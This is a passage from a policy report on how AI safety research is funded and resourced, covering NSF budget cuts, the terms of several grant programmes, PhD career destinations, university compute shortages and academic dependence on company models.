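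The NSF then withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* reports that, according to an NSF spokesman, the agency had moved the money to invest in its own priorities, in line with the administration's. Unnamed sources said the money would likely go to AI and quantum computing. The agency does not have to return unspent funds this year, so researchers may still receive the money later, for topics that the administration prefers. Some of it could fund AI safety, but a programme that uses AI to speed up chemistry, for example, would not support research on whether AI systems are honest.

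Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the NSF had awarded about 6,200 grants by mid-September 2026, down from 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The money committed fell proportionally less, from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion.

A change in how the NSF pays its grants explains part of the difference. It used to pay many grants in yearly instalments. It now mostly pays new grants in full at the start and has been paying off older ones early, according to a *Nature* report relayed in Chinese in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026). According to the same report, the agency was expected to make about 6,100 new awards for the year, 46 percent below the 2021–2024 average and the fewest since the early 1980s.

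Suppose a programme has $30 million a year and makes three-year grants of $100,000 a year. If it pays in annual instalments, it can start 100 grants each year and keep 300 running. If it switches to paying new grants in full at the start, each one costs $300,000 upfront. The 200 older grants still need $20 million in the first year, so the remaining $10 million can start only 33 new grants. The programme can start 67 in the second year and 100 in the third. If it instead paid off all its older grants immediately, it would start none in the first year and 100 in the second.

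This part of the decline should therefore reverse if the budget holds, and the lasting loss is smaller than the record low in new awards suggests. But a later recovery would not help a professor who needed a grant in 2026 to admit a student.

Money also moved within the agency. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares 2024 with the spending plan for 2026. The main research account was exactly the same size in both years. The directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which supports product and company development, grew by 46 percent to $901 million, while the six traditional research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Only a third of that $860 million went to the technology directorate, and most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, administration and polar programmes.

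Social sciences lost 40 percent and biology 27 percent. Computing, the directorate that matters most for AI safety, lost less, but still more than the 5 percent that Congress had directed as the maximum for any directorate. The technology directorate is a poor substitute source of funding for open-ended academic work. By law, 41 percent of its 2025 budget went to small businesses, and its new $1.5 billion X-Labs programme pays teams through contracts tied to milestones.

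NSF's leaders dispute that they are abandoning basic science. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, promises calls for discovery-focused research that will not require applicants to plan for later development. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* reports a dozen new calls, including some for computing systems. These calls could suit open-ended safety questions well, but the money depends on Congress.

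For 2027 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 55 percent, to $3.96 billion. The request still favoured AI, which NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists as one of two "frontier initiatives", alongside quantum information science. Widder reports that under the request the share of applications that win a grant would fall from 19 percent to 7 percent. The technology directorate would lose 43 percent of its funding.

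Neither chamber of Congress has accepted this. The House committee proposed $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, describes the Senate committee's draft of 12 November as a modest increase, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the sum as $8.8 billion. The Senate draft would keep universities' overhead rates at the levels they negotiated for 2024. In late November the two chambers had not agreed on a final figure, and the temporary law keeping the agencies open ran until 11 December.

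The dispute over the proposed 2027 cut may matter less than it seems. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026, but universities still received far fewer grants because the agency did not spend the money as Congress had intended.

### Whether money is short

Funding for AI safety as a whole has grown too fast for a simple claim of shortage to be convincing. If Coefficient meets its forecast, its yearly commitments will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Universities also receive more, with an estimated $40 million for 2025. That is more than thirty times the yearly amount from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which gave technical work about $3.5 million over three years.

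Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, also wrote in its 2025 call that it had "funding available to spend substantially more depending on the quality of applications received". This supports the explanation that too few people are able to use more money, but less strongly than it seems to, because the funder decides what counts as quality and had already listed the topics it wanted. A researcher with a strong idea on another topic would not be counted as unmet demand.

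Some good proposals at the NSF went without money, at least for a time. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) describes 33 proposals connected to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale that had passed peer review and won agency staff's approval. The office that finalises grants normally takes ten days, but it had held these for an average of 91 days. The agency lifted the formal hold on three of the universities in late May and released a few of the grants. Widder cites an internal memo instructing staff to withdraw recommendations for awards already in the queue. These cases concern science in general, and few or none of the proposals may have been about AI safety.

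The NSF's losses are nevertheless large compared with the philanthropic gains. The agency spends roughly $1 billion a year on computer science, so a cut of more than 5 percent removes over $50 million, which is more than the estimated $40 million of philanthropic money for technical safety research at universities. Most of the lost money would have gone to subjects other than safety. But when a computer science department admits fewer students, fewer people there might choose to work on safety, and a new safety grant cannot quickly replace a professor's other funding.

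Taken together, the records suggest that money for AI safety is growing quickly, mostly outside universities, while the general research money that American academic groups rely on has become scarcer and harder to predict. So a safety researcher at a university could reasonably complain of a shortage of money in the same year that a funder complains of too few good proposals.

### What the records leave out

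Companies do not publish comparable figures for their own safety research. One estimate, from about 2023, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is the size of their safety teams multiplied by a typical salary, then doubled to cover other costs. It depends heavily on the number of people counted and probably allows too little for computing. By the same method, a hypothetical company with 300 safety researchers on $335,000 each would spend about $200 million a year, five times the estimate for technical research at all universities. Without actual figures, nobody can test what economic theory predicts about companies' safety spending.

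Definitions change the totals as much as new money does. One count of public grants, limited to risks from advanced AI, put funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at about $64 million in 2024. The foundation's own figure is $168 million, more than two and a half times as much. The higher figure covers security and fieldbuilding, and may include grants that were not yet public. Comparing the lower 2024 figure with the foundation's own figure for 2025 gives more than a fivefold increase, although its giving only roughly doubled.

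A broad definition of AI safety would also make universities look better funded. Many academics work on robustness or interpretability with grants not labeled as AI safety. If a tenth of the NSF's computer science money counted, it would add about $100 million a year to the $40 million from philanthropists. By one rough estimate, academia contributed about as much to AI safety as effective altruist philanthropists did, even with loosely related work heavily discounted.

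Grant lists also do not show how open-ended a project is. An entry such as "UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab" gives a recipient and a sum, and the sum could pay for five years of exploration or for a series of narrow experiments.

Ideas that researchers never submit are the hardest to find in funding records. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own investigations, so for much of its funding there are no rejected applications to count. Ohio State lists two of the foundation's AI programmes as accepting applications at any time, one for building the field's capacity and one for people changing careers. A professor with a research idea that fits neither would have to wait for a suitable call or approach the foundation informally. Low success rates also keep ideas out of the records. If the NSF funded only 7 percent of applications, many researchers would sensibly stop applying, and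 the fall in applications could look like a fall in demand.

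## What calls for proposals ask for and reward

Funding records omit the ideas that researchers never submit, but funders' calls for proposals give some indication of what those ideas might be. Applicants read a call closely because a proposal that ignores the stated criteria wastes weeks of work. The published terms are therefore good evidence of what a funder wanted and what applicants had reason to promise, but not of what applicants would otherwise have studied. A professor who had planned an interpretability project for years might submit almost the same proposal as one who thought of it the day the call came out.

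### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5 percent of applications succeeded, compared with about 19 percent at the NSF.

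Only about one application in eight reached the shortlist, but three in five of those that did won a grant. At the first stage, the Institute assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. An open-ended proposal may do well on innovation but will probably do worse on feasibility, which is hard to show without a settled method, and on actionability, which is hard to show before anyone knows what form the answer will take. The announcement gives no weights for the five criteria, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

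Shortlisted applicants then worked with the Institute's staff on their budgets, plans and "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. The staff's help probably saved some good ideas that had weak first drafts, but it also let the funder shape every project before approving it.

Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average grant of £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The true average may be a little different, because the Institute first described the £27 million as the total available and later as the amount awarded to "over 60" projects.

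OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for a dozen average grants. The company has said its money does not influence which projects are selected. The Institute announced OpenAI as a partner at the same time as the winners, so applicants had no public reason to write their proposals with OpenAI in mind. But they did know about Anthropic and Amazon, which had been partners from the start. Even if companies do not interfere with selection, applicants might propose different work when they know a company is paying for part of it.

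Some of the support also favours particular kinds of work. The Institute offers credits for cloud computing and commercial models, which are valuable for experiments but nearly useless for theory. It also advertises private investment for "commercial alignment solutions", an extra benefit for projects that could become products.

The first round is some of the better evidence that good alignment proposals were short of money. At £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The £12 million added later paid for roughly 27 more, and the Institute evidently had proposals it considered worth funding. This is evidence against the explanation that too few people are able to use more money, at least on this scale. The evidence would be weaker if the Institute lowered its standards to spend the extra money, and it did not explain in its announcement how reviewers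 ranked the proposals.

The awards do not look especially narrow either. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, among other things, what happens when designers can deliberately make a system forget things, which they cannot do with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, in the hope of steering models towards aligned behaviour. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. None of these projects is an attempt to lower a failure rate on one test set. However, the Institute picked the three to illustrate the range of its awards, so the other 57 may be more conventional.

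The Institute said when it announced the winners that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. According to its website, the Alignment Project is now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants therefore had no second round in which to submit an improved proposal, and it is hard to plan long-term research around a call that may not be repeated.

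### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's dedicated safety programme invited proposals in May 2023 and January 2024, but it has since ended and the call is archived. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 for up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million for up to four. The $10 million available each year could fund, for example, five smaller and four larger grants at full size.

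These were generous terms for academic computer science. A full grant was $267,000 to $375,000 a year, about three or four times the ordinary NSF grants that Henley described, and four years is long enough for most of a doctorate. No AI company was a partner, and the NSF barred employees of its two philanthropic partners from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

The NSF also defined the subject broadly, asking for general theories and principles rather than solutions to specific cases. It welcomed new ways to inspect the internal logic of models, and the failures it wanted researchers to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment.

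The difficulty for open-ended work lay in the form of the proposal. Every applicant had to fill four labelled sections, and the NSF returned any proposal without all four unread by reviewers. The sections covered:

- the components of the system and why they suited it
- a plain-language rationale for a notion of safety that was either mathematically precise or based on experiment
- the conditions under which the system would be safe, with a technique for measuring how safe it was
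- a plan for validating that technique through simulation, prototypes and tests on a real system, which could be a small one

Suppose a researcher wanted this money to study how people could check the honesty of a system more capable than they are. She would have to define honesty in the proposal, say when it holds and explain how she would confirm her measurements, without a reliable way to identify a model's beliefs. She could instead propose to train a small model to lie about facts she already knows and build a detector that catches 95 percent of the lies. This project is sound and fits all four sections, but it leaves out the hard part, which is detecting lies when the model knows more than its examiners and nobody has the correct answers to compare against.

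Requiring precise claims was reasonable because plenty of ordinary machine learning research can claim to improve safety, and precise claims make relabelled work easier to spot. The NSF excluded projects whose safety benefit came mainly from better performance on standard tasks. But the requirement most disadvantages proposals on questions where a precise claim would be the main result of the research.

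The NSF programme also excluded research on defending systems against attackers. Three years later, the NSF helped set up another programme in which such defences were one of three priority areas. A specialist in attacks on AI models would have been ineligible for the first programme but well suited to the second with the same research. A count of grants by topic would show a shift towards security, some of which would reflect only what funders chose to support.

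### AI Forge

That second programme is AI Forge, which the NSF developed with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for speculative research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, works with them. AI Forge covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and companies play a larger part in it than in either programme above.

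Official documents confirm that companies helped define the topics. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas. It traces them partly to a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials reached a consensus. The guide does not name the companies and lists no universities among the participants, although universities are to do the research.

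DARPA makes the same case for public money as Nelson and Arrow. It writes that the military needs AI systems that work in life-or-death situations, and that the resulting problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. In *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge justifies involving companies by saying that they have the large models and computing power, while universities have deep research and future talent. Some research needs both and is therefore "difficult to pursue in either environment alone". If this is right, AI Forge should help academics whose main obstacle is access to models.

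The agencies also want companies to use the results. They hope to make these research directions less risky until companies are willing to invest in them, much like the handover from university to firm in Aghion and colleagues' model. DARPA tells companies that joining will strengthen their national security credentials, let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems, and let them benefit from university talent. Intellectual property from the projects is to be open for others to use, so competitors and outside researchers should benefit too.

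It is hard to say whether the companies' presence influenced the list of challenges. A company has little reason to pay for research with no commercial payoff, but it may have good reason to want the public to pay for research it can use later. It may also simply know which problems are hard. The guide would look much the same under either explanation. Telling them apart would require comparing the list with one drawn up by similar experts without the companies.

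Some of the challenges are among the most open-ended in safety research. One is how to evaluate AI systems that do science better than human experts can, a problem closely related to honesty. DARPA notes that success in such work may depend on judgement, contested evidence and later validation. Another challenge is to make models recognise the limits of their competence and ask for human help.

The schedule is much more restrictive. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described projects lasting up to one year, with budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million including overhead, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Computing costs are separate, and each project ends with a demonstration to a governing council.

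A twelve-month grant is awkward for a university because a doctoral student needs five years of funding. At $91,000 per student per year, $1.5 million would pay for about 16 doctoral students, but only for one year. Most teams would probably hire postdoctoral researchers and engineers instead, or move existing students from other projects. The money therefore suits laboratories that already have a trained team and a method to scale up.

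DARPA also plans to revise the challenges every six months, so it could drop a challenge while a team is still working on it. A university that fails in one cycle can apply again, but only with an idea that fits the new list.

One of the challenges concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which attackers can gradually corrupt through the data the systems learn from. DARPA holds that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make them secure, so the challenge does not cover research on whether the military should deploy them at all.

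Each university could submit only one five-page abstract, on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. Much of the competition therefore took place within universities, before the funder saw any proposals. If ten groups at a university had ideas, nine had to drop out, and administrators were likely to choose the one they expected to win. Any published success rate would leave out the proposals that universities held back.

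The non-profit Riverside Research collects the abstracts, and the governing council chooses which teams will pitch their projects and which will win. GovSignals lists the government sponsors and the universities involved but does not name the council's members, so it is unclear whether companies have a vote. DARPA says industry will join universities and government in a forum to "fund, guide, and manage" the projects.

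AI Forge seems to have made no awards yet. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and Granted AI, a commercial grants directory, gives the application deadline as 24 August 2026. The programme's website listed 129 institutions but no active projects in late August, and DARPA's programme page still mentioned no awards in late October. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that the US defence department, now called the Department of War, announced $40 million for AI Forge. That would cover 26 projects of the maximum size if none of it went on computing or administration.

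The short schedule is a choice, not a requirement of defence funding. In October 2026 the same department was funding a five-year, $7.5 million project on the mathematical foundations of reliable AI, led by Rutgers University. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million. The project costs $1.5 million a year, the same as one full AI Forge project, but it involves five universities and lasts five times as long. A group in the project can admit a student in the first year and expect to fund her until she graduates.

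### Funds that companies pay for

Companies have also set up their own grant programmes. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund together with philanthropists, as The Decoder reported. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the money at first. According to Longterm Wiki, Meridian closed, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the four companies belong, has managed the fund directly since June 2025. Longterm Wiki also says this gave the Forum more control over grants and priorities. The wiki is a weak source for that claim, but the change did remove an independent organisation between the companies and the researchers.

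The Forum has reportedly reserved the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects. This would fit the theory that companies prefer results they can use soon, but the fund's small size could also explain it. With a few million dollars left and no promise of more, any careful manager might choose small projects that are certain to finish.

OpenAI's Superalignment grants show that a company can ask for very open-ended work. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, half of it from Eric Schmidt. It offered university laboratories, non-profits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI required no previous experience in alignment and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline.

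OpenAI also had its own research to promote. One of the grant topics it listed was how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and it published its own paper on it the same day. This may be the clearest case of a company steering academics towards its agenda, though the agenda was an ambitious long-term question with no obvious product. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants, so any researcher who had been moving into the field at its invitation lost the group most interested in the results.

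Companies have the most direct say in industry–university research centres, a model that the NSF has used for decades. Member companies pay fees, and their representatives on an advisory board choose among the professors' proposals. Ohio State's *CRAIG Overview and Mission* describes one such centre, for responsible AI. In 2026 the centre published its call on 1 April and asked for brief proposals by 27 April. Company members and the centre's academic leaders then picked eight to ten finalists, gave them feedback and helped each find a partner at another university. The finalists presented to the advisory board for 20 minutes each in early June, and the board was due to choose on 15 June.

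This arrangement has the advantage of speed. The whole process took eleven weeks, less than the three months that the NSF gave applicants just to write a proposal for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. But a professor who wants the money has to interest the companies twice, and they can help rewrite her idea in between. If company influence on topics is detectable anywhere, it should be detectable here, and comparing each finalist's first and final proposals would be a good way to look for it.

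### Longer and more open programmes

Britain has two programmes that allow more time or more freedom than most of these. One is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run over several years by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aims to develop AI whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety, by having a "gatekeeper" check them against a formal model of the world. Some of the mathematics this needs did not exist when the programme began, and ARIA has paid academics to develop it.

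Safeguarded AI is ambitious but has a restricted scope. ARIA gives each programme to a director, who publishes a thesis and then funds work that supports it. The programme can fund years of difficult theory by mathematicians who share the director's vision, but those who think formal guarantees are the wrong approach to AI safety will have to find another funder. Although no company set this agenda, it is narrower in approach than the Alignment Project, which funded economics, physics-inspired training methods and much else.

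The UK's new fundamental AI laboratories give applicants the most freedom, letting them choose their own research programme. In March 2026 the government invited researchers to propose a laboratory for "blue sky" work, with up to £40 million over six years and computing time worth tens of millions more. DSIT's press release, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, describes the work the government wanted as bold and high-risk.

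Only about a fifth of the money was certain at the outset. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the call from the research council in charge, offered a first research grant with a full cost of up to £7.5 million over 18 months. The council would pay up to 80 percent, or £6 million, and the universities would cover the rest. The council would also provide up to £1.9 million for training students over the full six years. The remaining £32 million depended on a review after the first stage, according to C2D3's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a notice to Cambridge researchers. This gives a laboratory with a six-year plan a strong reason to produce impressive results within 18 months.

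In June the government chose two laboratories instead of one and raised the total funding by half, to £60 million, according to *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. Each laboratory can receive up to £30 million, which is a quarter less than the original offer but may be more than all 60 Alignment Project projects receive combined. Each laboratory has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student, which should be enough to fund a whole doctorate.

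DSIT says the two laboratories are meant to make AI cheaper, more dependable and easier to adopt. University College London leads one, which will build open-source models and try to reduce false answers. Oxford leads the other, which will look for ways to train AI without vast central computing facilities. Neither is a safety laboratory, though some of this work may well make systems safer. A system that runs on ordinary computers is also harder for anyone to monitor or withdraw, which the announcement does not mention.

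Raia Hadsell chaired the panel that assessed the applications. She is a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the government's AI ambassadors, as Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* also reported. The panel chose the London laboratory led by David Barber, who says it will reduce dependence on the small number of companies that supply models. Google is one of those companies, so the choice is slight evidence against the idea that a panel with a company scientist on it will favour work that does not threaten the company's business. It does not rule out subtler effects, since the losing applications are not public.

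### The terms compared

A dash in this table stands for no known figure.

| Programme | Who set the topics | Grant size | Duration | What the funder looked for | Success rate | Is open-ended work eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | AI Security Institute | £50,000 to £1 million | — | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, capable team | At most 7.5% | Yes, with a theory of change |
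| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | NSF and two philanthropic partners | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | Up to three or four years | A precise notion of safety and a plan to validate it | — | Partly |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Government agencies and eight companies | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle | 12 months | Fit with one of 15 challenges | No known awards | In topic, but hardly in schedule |
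| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Fund managers, now the companies' industry body | — | — | Reportedly narrow scope | — | Probably little |
| Superalignment grants, 2023–24 | OpenAI | $100,000 to $2 million | One year for student fellowships | Ideas for controlling systems more capable than people | — | Yes |
| Safeguarded AI, since 2024 | ARIA's programme director | Varies | Several years | Contribution to AI with mathematical guarantees | — | Within one approach |
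| UK fundamental AI laboratories, 2026 | Applicants | Up to £30 million each | Six years, with a review planned after 18 months | Bold, high-risk research and a strong record | Two winners; number of applicants unknown | Yes, but safety is not the main aim |

Calls that involve companies do not consistently have narrower terms. The NSF programme demanded the most precise safety claims and had no company partner. OpenAI invited work on one of the most open-ended questions in the field, and the Alignment Project funded speculative theory with money from several AI companies. AI Forge involves companies and has a very short schedule, but the military's other grants show that the schedule could easily have been longer.

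These calls therefore give more support to the claim that grant design narrows research than to the claim that companies narrow it, but the support is modest. Seven programmes are too few to separate the effect of company involvement from differences in country, budget and date, and the documents record only what funders requested. A strict call may not change the research if applicants tailor their proposals to the funder and then follow their own interests once funded. This is harder under a contract that pays by milestone or ends in a demonstration, so the terms that apply after an award may matter more than the selection criteria.

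Timing also limits researchers. By late 2026 the NSF had archived its safety call, the Alignment Project had closed and the British laboratories competition had selected its winners. An American professor with an open-ended safety question could wait for the next AI Forge cycle, persuade her university to choose her idea over competing ones, and promise a demonstration within a year. Otherwise she could apply to the NSF's general programmes, where grants had become much scarcer, or approach one of the few private foundations.

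## Counts of researchers, computing power and access to models

A professor who wins a grant still needs students to do the work, chips to run experiments and a model to study. Companies compete with universities for the students and chips, and they own most of the leading models. The usual baseline for measuring the companies' lead is a 2023 analysis whose data end in 2020 or 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Newer data differ from that analysis most on graduates.

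### Where new PhDs go

In 2004, 21 percent of new computer science PhDs specialising in AI at North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020, almost 70 percent did. Companies were also hiring about eight times as many AI professors away from universities as in 2006, while the total number of computer science faculty grew much more slowly.

Industry's share of the graduates reached 77 percent in 2022 but fell to 65 percent by 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The 2024 figure is 63 percent if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. Stanford HAI says the decline challenges the story of a brain drain from universities.

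Companies still hired about as many of these graduates, 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who went to universities rose from 79 to 145, so academia took nearly all the increase. A first academic job is often a temporary postdoctoral post, however, and the figures do not cover research topics. If one in ten of the 145 studied safety, the field would gain about 15 people a year across the United States and Canada.

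These figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) sends to North American departments that award doctorates. Its response rate among US institutions averages 73 percent, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The survey leaves out Europe and Asia and counts AI specialists narrowly. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 4,854 "AI-relevant" PhDs from US universities in 2022, more than ten times the survey's number. It also reports that 70 percent joined the private sector in 2023, close to the survey's 72 percent, though Fortune's figure may come from the same data.

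The newest survey results cover all of computing, where industry was still the most common destination for new doctoral graduates in 2025. CRA reports that the number of computer science doctorates awarded that year rose 16 percent to a record 1,351 in the departments it follows over time, while new enrolments in computer science doctorates fell 15 percent. Most of this smaller entering class would graduate around 2030, so there may be fewer future supervisors even if a larger share of graduates choose universities. The fall in enrolments coincided with the disruption at the NSF, but visa policy could matter as much, because international applicants outnumber domestic ones by more than four to one.

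### Who builds the leading models

The 2023 analysis measured companies' lead in models in three ways. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. In image recognition, companies' models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, as academic ones. Across 20 standard tests, companies held the best result, alone or with a university, 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020. Counting joint results as industry's understates the universities' contribution.

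In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) ranked 650 notable models by the computing power used to train them. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of the top quarter in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Companies working alone built 81 percent in 2022.

In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists, or 92 percent. Universities produced one alone and five with companies. The 2021 figure of 96 percent covered only the ten largest models, so the lower figure for 2025 does not show that the companies' lead has shrunk. The 2025 list, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, also includes models that are influential or widely cited.

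Companies' share of published research, by contrast, has recently fallen. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) followed five conferences to 2024 and found a notable decline since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The decline could leave academics with more influence over what the conferences discuss, but it could also mean that companies now keep more of their results to themselves, and a count of papers cannot show which is happening. If companies are keeping more to themselves, outsiders know less about the models that matter most for safety.

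### What a university laboratory can train

Universities can study safety without building the leading models, but many experiments involve training a model. Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Teams with a company author used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30 percent of these company-affiliated teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

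Money is only one of the reasons they give for the gap in computing power between universities and companies. Universities seldom employ the specialist engineers needed to run large clusters, since doctoral research is often done by one person or a small team. Several leading company laboratories belong to cloud providers and get computing cheaply or free. Academics also work on a wider range of subjects, many of which need little computing, so part of the gap is due to choice.

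Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for an effect on subject matter in about 1.2 million publications. In subfields where abstracts mentioned computing power more often between 2012 and 2021, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell. Lack of compute could have pushed academics out, but companies may instead have moved into the subfields with the most commercial promise and brought their computing with them.

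*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources in April 2024. Most were doctoral students. They typically had access to one to eight chips for days at a time, or for weeks if they were better supplied. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent said their institution's cluster could not run a single job across several machines. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so people frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to reply.

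The researchers then measured how long it would take to train well-known models on such hardware. They timed a few training steps and multiplied up to a full run, having searched for the fastest settings. The results for Pythia, a family of open language models made for research, were:

| Parameters | Days on four A100 chips | Days on eight newer H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 1 |
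| 410 million | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |

Four A100s in one machine cost about $85,000. Careful tuning cut the training time for the one-billion-parameter model from 41 days to 18, making it feasible for the better-equipped respondents. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this as more encouraging than academics tend to assume, which is true for a single run. But the estimates leave out the failed runs, queues and comparisons between versions that a real project involves. Only 17 percent of respondents trained even models of under a billion parameters from scratch. Most adapted existing models or trained small ones.

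Since that survey, chips have become cheaper to use, but companies have bought far more of them. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A laboratory with the same four chips in 2026 as in 2024 therefore has about one eleventh of its former share of the total. It can still run the same experiments, but they are now further in scale from the systems whose safety is in question.

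### Dependence without a grant

Most academics respond by studying models that companies have already trained. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, as did 86 percent of the purely academic papers. Companies produced nearly all such models. Companies' share of the models, datasets and earlier results that the papers depended on most was at least three times their share of publications in the field.

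That comparison slightly overstates the point, since a widely useful model is likely to attract more citations than the average paper. Aitken and colleagues say their count does not prove corporate capture. They write that proving it would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions without the companies' models.

A company can influence a field by deciding what to release. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers that studied BERT and related models in 2019 and 65 in 2021. Those researchers didn't need a grant from Google to make BERT a sensible choice, because it was good and free.

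People could also download BERT and keep it. Many newer models are available only through an API, which lets researchers send questions to the company's computers and receive answers. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as API-only. Studies that rely on these models can run into four kinds of limits.

Price is the most obvious barrier to access. A team might test six models for honesty with 5,000 questions, asking each model every question ten times because the answers vary. That makes 300,000 answers. At 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and $10 per million tokens, the study would cost $6,000. The North Carolina student in the first section had $4,658 a year for all computer services. The team could perhaps afford the study once, but not every time a company updates its model.

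Companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards, which researchers must try to do to test them. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed that companies offer two protections to outside testers who act in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue these testers, and under a technical safe harbour, they would promise not to suspend their accounts. Much would depend on who decides what counts as good faith, and the group suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet the testers. The promises would make existing access safer to use, but would not lower its price or let anyone examine a model's internal workings.

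Companies also withdraw models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave customers three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a code-writing model that many academic papers relied on. It kept the model available to researchers only after they objected. When a company retires a model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it or check a surprising result. This is a risk for doctoral students who build a thesis around one commercial model, and their supervisors can do little about it.

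Access to models is the hardest of these limits to overcome with money. An API returns text and sometimes a few probabilities, but interpretability researchers need the values a model computes internally as it runs. To explain how a model acquired a behavior, they also need its training data and code. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, which Stanford HAI notes makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and validate safety claims.

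### Open models and donated computing

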